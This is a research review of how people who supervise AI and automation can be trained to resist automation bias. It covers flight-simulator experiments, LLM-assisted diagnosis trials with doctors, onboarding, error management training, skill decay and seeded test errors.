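Teaching people about automation bias can make them follow fewer wrong recommendations, but in the most direct experiment it did not help them notice problems the automation had missed. It is still unknown whether a longer course in AI literacy does better. The main trials with doctors gave the course to every participant, so they have no untrained group for comparison.

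### Warnings, orders and explanations

In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a series of experiments on a simple flight simulator. Students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and told the student what to do.

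*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which half of 80 students had an automated aid. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, they missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, they followed it 65% of the time.

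The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but they put the figure at about 81%. A lesson on the aid's fallibility would have repeated what they already believed. They also handled more events correctly overall than the unaided students (89 out of 100 against 84), so ignoring the aid would have been a mistake.

Aviation Today describes an even starker case from simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco. Although the pilots were reminded beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they would have passed a written test on the subject.

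The researchers then compared different kinds of training in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the aid gave six wrong instructions in each session.

| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They *can* check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 (64%) |
| They *must* check it | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check it, because people tend to make omission and commission errors, and here is how to avoid them | 2.59 (43%) |

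Explaining the errors was the only measure the researchers found to reduce commission errors. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every instruction from the aid, but this made no measurable difference.

It is less certain that adding the explanation to the order to check prevented more errors. Skitka reports a significant difference between the last two rows, but the published averages and spreads suggest a weaker result. By a standard calculation, the explanation and the order together prevented between 0.4 and 2.1 errors compared with the first row. Compared with the order alone, they could have led to anywhere from 1.7 fewer errors to 0.2 more.

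No form of instruction reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This may be because people need a cue to act on what they have learned. When the aid tells them to do the wrong thing, the message on the screen can remind them to check it. Nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event, so they would have to watch the gauges for the whole session, and knowing about omission errors doesn't make that easier.

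The EU's AI Act will require providers to enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias, and the explanation these students heard is roughly what that might involve. The result suggests that such awareness would help a radiologist somewhat when the software marks something harmless, but not at all when it misses a bleed. The experiment counted only errors, so it doesn't show whether students who heard the explanation also rejected more of the aid's correct instructions.

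### A second person, and a sense of responsibility

In the same experiment, half of the sessions used a two-person crew. The pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring. Skitka and colleagues found that crews missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone.

One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Another is that the co-pilots were busy with 75 multiplication problems, which the researchers had given them to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The result may therefore not apply to a colleague who has nothing else to do, or who forms an opinion before seeing what the automation recommends. But it does show that an employer can't assume a second person will catch the errors the first one missed.

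Making people accountable for their performance had similarly disappointing results. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in flight scenarios had no significant effect. However, the pilots differed in how accountable they felt, and this mattered more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

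That finding is a correlation, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. The experiment with 80 students found a similar correlation, in which those who thought the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions. So far, the evidence on how to produce a sense of responsibility shows only that telling people they are responsible isn't enough.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

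All of this instruction was brief. A longer course might achieve more, particularly one about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each doctor had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

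Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, these errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

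| | No inserted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

According to *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, the reasoning score gave doctors points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence they cited for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. The score is an average over all the cases, and even in the group that received flawed advice, half the cases had no inserted errors. If those doctors did as well as the others on the unaltered cases, they scored about 28 points lower than the others on the flawed ones.

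Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor received it and the researchers randomised only the errors. Untrained doctors might have lost 50 points on each flawed case, which would mean the course helped a great deal. They might equally have lost 28, or even less if the course made its graduates more comfortable with ChatGPT. The trial therefore does not support people who cite it as proof that AI literacy training fails.

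### Would any wrong information have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection to the trial, arguing that any wrong information would have had the same effect and that uniform scepticism towards AI is the wrong response.

The first part of the objection is right about the trial's design. No group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial can't show that doctors defer to AI in particular. If they would have trusted a misleading textbook just as much, a course on how LLMs work might not address the problem, and they would need practice in checking any suggested diagnosis against the patient's findings. Either way, a hospital has a problem, because an AI system can give the same bad advice to every doctor there.

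The comparison group received good advice, so some of the 14-point gap is the loss of that benefit, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it is unclear whether doctors with partly flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. They may have done better. In an earlier trial by the same research group, doctors without AI scored 42.6% on a similar test, while doctors in this trial scored 73.3% even though the advice contained errors in half of their cases. The doctors, and perhaps the cases, were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. But a course that taught doctors to disregard ChatGPT could easily have lowered their scores.

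### Does training help doctors benefit from AI?

The earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, involved 60 doctors who had all received AI training, including training on LLMs. The researchers then randomly gave half of them access to an LLM. Among the 58 who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups spent about the same time on each case. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

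According to the abstract, the result underlines the need for AI education. But everyone was trained, as in the later trial, so the 27.5 points measure the benefit of having the LLM, not of the training.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible untrained comparison group, since its doctors had access to an LLM without such a course. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors scored 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, although the LLM alone scored 16 points more than the unaided doctors. They closed about an eighth of that gap, while the trained doctors in Pakistan closed about 70% of theirs. Contrasts like this may explain why some papers, including *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, suggest that LLM support may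 help more when it comes with AI literacy training.

The comparison is weak, though, because the two trials used different doctors in different health systems. The unaided doctors in Pakistan also scored more than 30 points lower than those in the other trial, so they had far more room to improve. Even if training explains part of the difference, it may have worked by persuading doctors to follow the LLM more often, which raises scores when the LLM is right but causes commission errors when it is wrong.

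A pilot with medical students gives some evidence of both effects. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26, leaving 94 unchanged.

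Students in both groups that changed rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They evidently noticed that it had changed their minds, but couldn't reliably tell whether the change was for the better. Students who started with the lowest accuracy improved most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to improve. The researchers recommend coursework, practice with AI and teacher-led discussion. That may be good advice, but the pilot can't show what the lecture contributed because every student heard it.

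### Helping people to argue with the machine

Another approach is to change how people think about a particular answer just before they judge it. Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring information that supports what one already believes, and a traditional remedy is to make people consider the opposite. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried this with 192 people recruited online.

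Each participant answered four difficult questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They had help from an LLM, which was right on three of the four. Everyone received tips on how to question the LLM, such as asking for specific facts and presenting each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question. Half the participants first read arguments the LLM had written for both possible answers.

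Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Participants who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the LLM alone. When the LLM was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others. This exploratory result is useful because there was no matching loss in accuracy when the LLM was right. Telling half of the participants about a £6 bonus for effective questioning made no difference.

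The researchers also looked at 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer even though the LLM had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of them, the LLM switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew contradictions out of the LLM or pieced the answer together from several replies. Looking for contradictions can be taught, but the researchers point out that it would fail against a system that was consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

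In their second experiment, 106 freelancers judged an LLM's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half of them also received a list, written by the same LLM, of points to check. The freelancers with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it. Accepting every answer without any research would have resulted in a score of 75%.

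This result suggests that telling people to verify an LLM's answers is not enough. The freelancers spent up to 16 hours each verifying and became more confident in the LLM's answers, even when those answers were wrong. They lacked the background to know what the evidence meant. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which people and an LLM together had outperformed either alone, and concluded that the people had probably helped by knowing things the LLM didn't. A radiologist has such knowledge, so verifying may help her more than it helped the freelancers. The LLMs in both experiments are several generations old, and a newer system may make fewer errors that an amateur could find by searching online.

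### Teaching where one system fails

A radiologist with general AI literacy knows that diagnostic software can miss things, but not which scans to worry about. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends educating users about how AI works and its limits, but also asks what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark could mean to an ordinary user. It suggests giving people reports of how a particular model can be expected to behave.

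Mozannar and colleagues had already developed a way to teach this through worked cases, which they call onboarding. The method in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) assumes that people first decide whether to rely on the AI in a given case, using a mental picture of what it is good at. Onboarding tries to correct that picture:

1. A program chooses a small set of teaching cases, adding at each step the one that should improve the trainee's picture most. Each case stands for a whole region of similar ones.
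2. The trainee makes a decision on each case, in a setting like the real job.
3. The trainee receives feedback and learns whether relying on the AI would have been right there.
4. The trainee then meets new cases and has to judge which region they belong to.

For CT software, one region might be small bleeds next to the skull and another might be scans blurred by movement. The trainee would look at a few of each and see how the software did. This is partly failure exposure, but the failures come from the system's real record, and the trainee also sees where the software can be trusted.

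In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues added a short verbal description of each region and tested the method on two tasks. One was to spot traffic lights in photos taken on the road. People and the AI were each about 79% accurate alone, but people using the AI without onboarding were only 77.2% accurate. Onboarding with the chosen regions raised accuracy, but onboarding without them did not raise it significantly, so familiarity with the task seems unlikely to explain the gain.

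The other task was a set of exam questions on many subjects, which people answered with help from GPT-3.5. Onboarding had no effect on their accuracy, which was about 75% either way. The researchers attribute this to the wide gap in ability (the AI was 20 points better than the people) and to the fact that people could already read the AI's explanations.

The gap in ability is probably the more important reason. Someone who knows that the AI struggles with blurred traffic lights can look for herself, but if it struggles with questions about law, she may have no idea what the right answer is. If this gap does matter more, onboarding suits a radiologist, who can read the scan without the software, better than it suits someone overseeing an AI agent that writes code she couldn't write. The person overseeing the agent would have to respond to a warning by running another test or asking an expert.

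*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) starts from the failure with LLMs and divides the teaching into stages, any of which can go wrong. Somebody has to find groups of cases in which the system often fails and describe them in terms people can understand. The user must then recognise that a new case fits one of the descriptions, which turns out to be hard.

The paper also proposes measuring success by whether users can predict when the system will be wrong, instead of by how many questions they and the system answer correctly together. This is a sensible measure for supervisors, because someone who foresees an error can stop or escalate even if she can't supply the right answer. But it isn't sufficient by itself, since the pilots who shut down their engines could also have said when a fire message should not be trusted.

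Onboarding takes more work than a general course because somebody must collect the system's errors, establish the right answers, and do both again when the vendor changes the software. A hospital could start with the cases its radiologists have corrected, though these would leave out the errors that nobody caught.

### No trial has yet randomised a course for professionals

A search found no trials that randomly assigned professionals to AI literacy training or to no such training and then measured how well they caught AI errors. The search was not exhaustive, so such a trial may exist.

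The closest existing studies all have important gaps. The flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues varied the instruction and counted errors, but it used students and a few minutes of teaching. The onboarding experiments compared people with and without teaching, but only on simple tasks or exam questions. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an AI literacy lesson against a control condition. Its 141 trainees played an LLM going through training, then rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in the control group. But the study was about resistance to persuasion by AI, and participants' ratings of their own literacy don't show whether they would catch an AI's errors.

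The missing trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take doctors who have not had the course, teach half of them, and give all of them the same mixture of good and flawed advice that Qazi and colleagues used. They could then compare the two groups on the flawed cases to see whether the course helps doctors catch errors, and on the unaltered cases to see whether it makes them too suspicious. If the doctors in the 2025 trial really lost about 28 points on each flawed case, a rough calculation suggests that a trial of similar size could detect the effect of a course that halved that loss. The untrained half could take the course afterwards.

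The group in Pakistan has since tested an on-screen accuracy cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). All the doctors in that study had again been trained.

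## How can training be fitted to the limits of attention and memory?

Training fits the limits of attention and memory best when difficulty increases in steps, trainees quickly learn whether each decision was right, and they practice each skill again before it fades. Most of the evidence comes from studies of pilots, doctors and people learning software. Few researchers have tested these principles on people who supervise AI.

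### Why difficulty adds up

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about, and it has room for only a few unfamiliar items. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, starts from this limit. It distinguishes *intrinsic load*, which comes from the material and grows with the number of things the learner has to relate to one another, from *extraneous load*, which comes from poor presentation. Both use the same capacity, so a badly presented course leaves less room for learning.

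A radiologist learning to check CT software has to relate the brightness, shape and position of each highlighted region to the patient's symptoms and the software's probability score. If the explanation of the score is in a printed manual, she also has to remember figures while looking between the page and the screen, which doesn't help her learn to recognise bleeding. Putting the explanation next to the score would free some of her attention and memory for the scan.

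People can get around the limit by drawing on long-term memory. An experienced radiologist recognises a typical calcification as one thing, while a beginner has to piece it together from several features. The same exercise can therefore overload a first-year resident and bore a consultant, and detailed guidance that helps the resident can hinder the consultant.

The theory is more useful for suggesting designs than for predicting results, because researchers cannot reliably measure the two kinds of load separately. As a result, people can explain almost any failed course afterwards by saying that the load was too high.

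### From single skills to the whole job

If attention and memory are limited, trainees should practise single skills before the whole task. The radiologist might first learn to interpret the probability score, then to search the unmarked parts of a scan, and finally to do both under time pressure.

A trainee should start with worked cases, in which an instructor goes through a scan aloud and explains why the software's finding is wrong. A beginner without a method to follow uses much of her working memory guessing what to do next. In later cases the instructor can stop halfway and let the trainee finish, then gradually hand over more until she works alone.

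The course should then add her other duties one at a time, starting perhaps with a few phone calls. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, so the course can't leave these duties out. A trainee who has only read scans in silence hasn't practised under the conditions where she is most likely to make mistakes.

The cases should also vary, even though trainees may do worse during practice as a result. Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, describe a 1979 experiment in which people learned three movements, practising them either one at a time or in random order. Those who practised one at a time did better during training, but those who practised in random order did better on a later test. A radiologist who sees ten missed bleeds in a row knows what to look for in the eleventh scan, but at work she won't know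 this in advance.

A simulator needs to reproduce the cues, the time pressure, and the time and effort that checking takes. Looking like the workplace matters much less. AutoCAMS ran on an ordinary computer, but students had to take time from other tasks to open a reading, which is the same pressure that tempts a real supervisor to skip the check. Trainees would learn less from a perfect replica of a reading room if its software were never wrong. Physical realism matters more for physical skills, so a remote driver needs a steering wheel that responds properly.

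### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Instructors need a way to measure how close a trainee is to her limit, because they can't see it in her face. The usual questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The simplest version averages the six ratings into a score out of 100. Instructors can also give the trainee a small extra task, such as pressing a key when a light comes on, and see whether her reactions slow. Neither method is enough alone. In the remote-assistance experiment described earlier, for example, reactions stayed quick under extra load.

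To measure situation awareness, the instructor can freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the radiologist, for example, which patients are waiting, which one is getting worse and whose scan will arrive next. Too many freezes would spoil the exercise, because she would start memorising whatever the instructor tends to ask about.

Supervisors can also have too little to do, and then their thoughts wander. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots, roughly every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. In one comparison, they reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with the autopilot on and about 7% of the time when they flew by hand without its guidance.

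The instructor needs to read these measures together. If the trainee reports a high workload and gets the freeze questions wrong, she probably has too much to do, and the instructor should take away a duty. If she reports a low workload and still gets them wrong, she has probably stopped paying attention. An easier exercise would make things worse, and an unannounced fault may help more. If she gets the questions right at a low workload, she is ready for the next step.

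### A three-hour session

The following session for a radiologist is an untested illustration, and its numbers are guesses that an instructor would adjust.

| Time | Exercise | Software errors | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Briefing on the software, its real error rate and the higher rate in the exercise | None | None |
| 0:15–0:40 | Four worked scans; she finishes the last one herself | One missed bleed, one harmless calcification marked as blood | She says what a marked region should look like if it is a bleed |
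| 0:40–1:10 | Eight scans without interruptions; the right answer follows each one | One missed bleed, one false mark | One freeze; workload rating |
| 1:10–1:20 | Break | | |
| 1:20–1:55 | Ten scans with phone calls; the answers come at the end | One missed bleed in a new place, one false mark of a new kind | One freeze; two questions about her thoughts; workload rating |
| 1:55–2:05 | Break | | |
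| 2:05–2:35 | Ten scans at night-shift pace, one of them urgent; the software stops working for the last three | One missed bleed, one false mark | Workload rating at the end |
| 2:35–3:00 | Debrief | | |

Suppose the trainee rates her workload at 85 in the block with phone calls and can't say during the freeze which patient is getting worse. The instructor could halve the calls in the last block and leave the scans as they are, since she coped when there were only scans. The last block has no freeze because an interruption would remind her to be watchful.

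After the worked cases, the software is wrong on six of the 25 scans it analyses, far more often than at work, which is why she is given the briefing. On the other 19, she practises accepting correct output, and the instructor can see whether she has begun to reject everything. She can learn from six errors, but they are too few to grade her on, because one lucky guess would change her score by 17 percentage points.

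In the debrief, the trainee should say what she saw and explain her decision before the instructor replays the record. That order makes it easier to tell whether she skipped a region, looked at it without noticing the bleed, or saw the bleed and trusted the software anyway. They should review a wrong override as well as the misses, and agree on something specific that she will do differently next time.

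Psychologists and trainers widely regard debriefing as worthwhile, but it is hard to say how much it adds here. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment on missed alarms, for example, the benefit may have come as much from the regular reviews of the trainees' fault records as from the failures themselves.

A hospital might do better to spread the three hours over several weeks, because people remember more from spaced practice than from the same amount of practice in one sitting. This is one of the oldest findings in the psychology of memory, but much of the research used simpler material than CT scans, so the size of the benefit for supervisors is uncertain.

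### Should trainees make their own mistakes?

Worked cases keep beginners from making errors. In *error management training*, trainees instead get some basic information and then tackle difficult tasks without instructions, while the trainer encourages them to make errors and learn from them. This differs from failure exposure, in which the machine makes the error.

Keith and Frese combined 24 studies of the method, with 2,183 participants. Their measure is Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. (It has nothing to do with the d' of signal detection theory.)

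| Comparison | Studies | d in favour of error management training | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 24 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.61 |
| Performance during training | 4 | −0.15 | −0.47 to 0.17 |
| Performance after training | 20 | 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.73 |
| Test tasks like those in training | 13 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Test tasks that need a new solution | 11 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 1.05 |
| Tasks with clear feedback | 17 | 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.76 |
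| Tasks with unclear feedback | 7 | 0.19 | −0.10 to 0.49 |

An overall d of 0.44 means that the average trainee did better than about two thirds of the comparison group. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) puts the average effect of workplace training at about 0.6. Keith and Frese's figure is lower but more impressive than it looks, because every comparison group in their analysis also received training.

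Part of the benefit comes from letting people explore, but encouraging errors seems to help too. Training that encouraged errors had an advantage of 0.58 over step-by-step instruction and 0.19 over free exploration without the encouragement. The second advantage is small, but the trainer only has to say a few sentences to get it.

The result for new problems is the most promising for supervisors, who will meet failures that their training didn't cover. Keith and Frese think that errors make people stop, plan and check their own progress, and that these habits carry over to unfamiliar tasks. *Self-regulatory processes in error management training* also reports that cognitive ability predicted performance on new tasks only among people trained to avoid errors. The method may therefore be particularly useful for trainees who don't learn quickly.

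Feedback is also unclear when supervising AI, which counts against the method. Someone learning a word processor sees at once when something is in the wrong place, but a radiologist who misses a bleed gets no such sign. The difference between clear and unclear feedback in the table could be due to chance, but one of the studies shows how the method may fail. Participants learned to search a database, where it is hard to tell a good set of results from a poor one, and those who made their own errors did much worse than those with a guide (d = −0.73).

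A second reason for doubt is that 21 of the 24 studies taught people to use software or search databases. The other three used simulated decision tasks, which are closer to a supervisor's job, and their results (0.33, 0.11 and −0.44) average zero. None of the 24 measured performance at work.

It seems reasonable to start with worked cases until the trainee knows how to check an output, then move to free practice in which the instructor welcomes errors and reveals every one. The three-hour session follows this sequence, which the meta-analysis did not test.

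Trainees can also learn from other people's errors. Keith and Frese describe a study in which firefighters worked through stories based on real incidents. Firefighters whose stories included a commander's mistakes later spotted more problems in new scenarios than those who had read success stories. This method would be cheap for training people who oversee AI agents, because they can discuss an incident, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, without a simulator.

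The approach may also work for teams. Gray (2019), in *Team Error Management Training*, trained 97 teams of three and found that the approach helped teams adapt more efficiently to a changed task.

### Making trainees practise good habits first

Training could also require good behaviour at the start and then let people choose. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, tried this with a task in which a machine-learning aid helps people watch the movements of ships.

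*Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an earlier study by the same group, describes a version of the task in which one ship among several is hostile. It may shadow the participant's ship by moving parallel to it, or hunt it by gradually coming closer. The evidence builds up over time, so the participant has to decide how long to watch before identifying the hostile ship. People usually decide too early, and they often fail to use an aid when it would help.

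In the training experiment, participants at first had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid. Then they could decide how much to collect and when to turn the aid on. They collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but performed better than they had in trials without it.

The habits therefore survived only in part, which explains the "(Some)" in the title. The comparison with unaided trials also does not distinguish the effect of forced practice from the effect of the aid itself, because a useful aid would improve performance even without forced practice. To separate the two, researchers would need a group that could use the aid freely from the start.

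The idea is still worth borrowing, because people may collect too little evidence when they have never found out how much better they do with more, and instructions don't solve that problem. A radiologist could spend the first part of a course searching every scan completely before the software's marks appear, so that she at least knows how many more bleeds she finds than when she takes a shortcut.

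### Which skills fade?

Trained skills fade, some faster than others. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. Performance had declined almost not at all immediately after training, but by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. It declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed.

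*Procedural skill retention and decay*, the 2025 meta-analysis that put the half-life of gains in accuracy at about six and a half months, also found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month. If that rate held steady, people would lose about a quarter of a standard deviation between quarterly refreshers and nearly a whole one between annual refreshers, almost everything they had gained. Forgetting usually slows down, so the annual loss is probably smaller. The analysis also covers only skills with a physical component, whereas checking an AI's output is mostly mental.

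Casner and colleagues studied both kinds of skill in 16 pilots who had spent most of their careers in automated aircraft. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with and without various automated systems. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and its on-screen guidance turned off.

Flying by hand without the automation, the pilots were a little rusty but mostly kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks that the computer normally handles for them. When they had to navigate with old-fashioned radio beacons, four of the 16 failed to set the correct final approach course, three descended below the permitted minimum, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed this part without an error of this kind.

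The researchers also made three instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally announce this.

| Number of pilots, out of 16 | Altimeter | Heading indicator | All airspeed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or triggered a stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
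| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed the problem, but many didn't verify what they saw. All five who failed to compare the faulty altimeter with a working one strayed from their altitude. Checking alone was not enough to prevent this, since seven of the 11 who did compare them also strayed.

The pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them otherwise. This is plausible, but with 16 pilots the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Absent-minded people might also fly worse for reasons other than lost skill. The study found weak skills but couldn't measure a decline, because nobody had tested these pilots years earlier.

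Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers think the airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Refresher training that repeats the same faults each year mostly tests whether people remember the previous session.

### Does AI erode the skill of finding polyps?

The most direct medical evidence is the Polish study in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas fell by six percentage points after AI came into routine use. Sánchez reports that the study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four centres, with a 95% interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after adjustment for other measured factors, but the periods before and after lasted only three months each, so the season or the mix of patients may have contributed. *Artificial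 Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution in interpreting the study.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

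The six experienced doctors had a detection rate of 28.3% before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate among the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. This final rate isn't evidence of lasting improvement, because several doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the final phase. Once the analysis allows for who did the examinations, the difference from the start almost disappears.

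The Norwegian trial does not clearly refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so a fairly large loss of skill remains possible. The two studies also addressed different questions, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while they still had AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. AI might make people less attentive while they are used to having it, and this effect might fade once they no longer have it.

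If that is right, the problem is more habit than lost ability, and a hospital can't solve it just by giving a radiologist a few unaided scans each week. The Polish doctors had unaided cases, and they did worse on those. The radiologist would also need to find out how she did, for example by comparing her reading with the software's after she has settled on her own.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later work than doctors who had trained without it. This is evidence against the worry that beginners who train with AI will never acquire the skill. However, the study compared only six doctors and used existing records instead of assigning doctors to a type of training, so individual talent could explain the result.

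The case for regular practice without the system is stronger for diagnosis and planning than for physical skills. Casner and colleagues recommend practicing the mental tasks more often and think ordinary computers may be good enough for this. A person who oversees a coding agent could solve one of its finished tasks herself each week before reading what it did.

### Fake threats in real luggage

Refreshers can't help much with attention during an ordinary shift, when errors are so rare that people stop expecting them. Airports address this with *threat image projection*. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and she gets a message afterwards whether she spotted the artificial threat or missed it.

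A screener may never see a real bomb in her career, but artificial threats let her keep practising the search and learn within seconds whether she was right. Her employer gets a record of how many she finds. The method also counteracts people's tendency to need more evidence before reporting things that rarely appear.

But seeding also increases false alarms, which almost tripled in the simulated breast-screening task described earlier. A false alarm at an airport leads to a bag search, but one in a hospital may frighten a patient and lead to a biopsy, so seeding could do more harm than good there.

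Adapting the method to AI requires faking the software's mistake as well as the case. For a radiologist, that could mean using an old scan with a confirmed bleed that the software had passed as clear. The hospital would have to keep her report on it out of any real patient's file. For someone who oversees an AI agent, the employer could plant a flaw in a copy of a finished run and block the result from being used, whatever she decides.

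The rate of seeding also needs thought. For a supervisor who meets one real error a week, as in the earlier example, one seeded error a day makes errors six times as common. They are still rare enough to catch her off guard, but she meets enough of them to get useful feedback each week. The set of seeded errors also has to change, or supervisors will learn to recognise those particular errors.

Supervisors should know that their employer plants errors, but not when. If they find out by accident, or are reprimanded as soon as they miss a planted error, they have good reason to flag everything that looks slightly odd.

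## When does changing the workstation, the shift or the organisation help more than training?

Training helps only if a well-trained supervisor could do the job under the existing conditions. If supervisors can't get the information they need, have too little time to check it, or aren't allowed to act on what they find, the employer has to change those conditions.

Training can't sharpen a remote agent's blurred picture of a school bus. Information can also be useless even when it is available. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice made the aircraft's speed readings inconsistent, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. A stall warning sounded, but with so many other alerts that the pilots struggled to recognise what was happening.

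If a careful reading of a head scan takes five minutes and 15 scans arrive every hour, the radiologist has 75 minutes of work to do in 60. A course might make her slightly faster, but it could hardly close the whole gap without teaching her to skip things. Similarly, a supervisor who lacks the authority to stop a system without phoning a manager will stop it late, however quickly she notices the fault.

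### What should the screen show?

A display is often the easiest thing to change. An earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues measured how much flawed advice harms the reasoning of AI-trained doctors. In a June 2026 preprint, they tested a possible remedy by randomly assigning 72 AI-trained doctors to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without an accuracy cue. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult or ignore the recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases.

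The first part of the cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating and a traffic light next to each recommendation, both calculated from the ratings of three LLMs from different families. Doctors who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). All 72 doctors had already taken a course on LLMs, so this gain was in addition to any benefit from the course.

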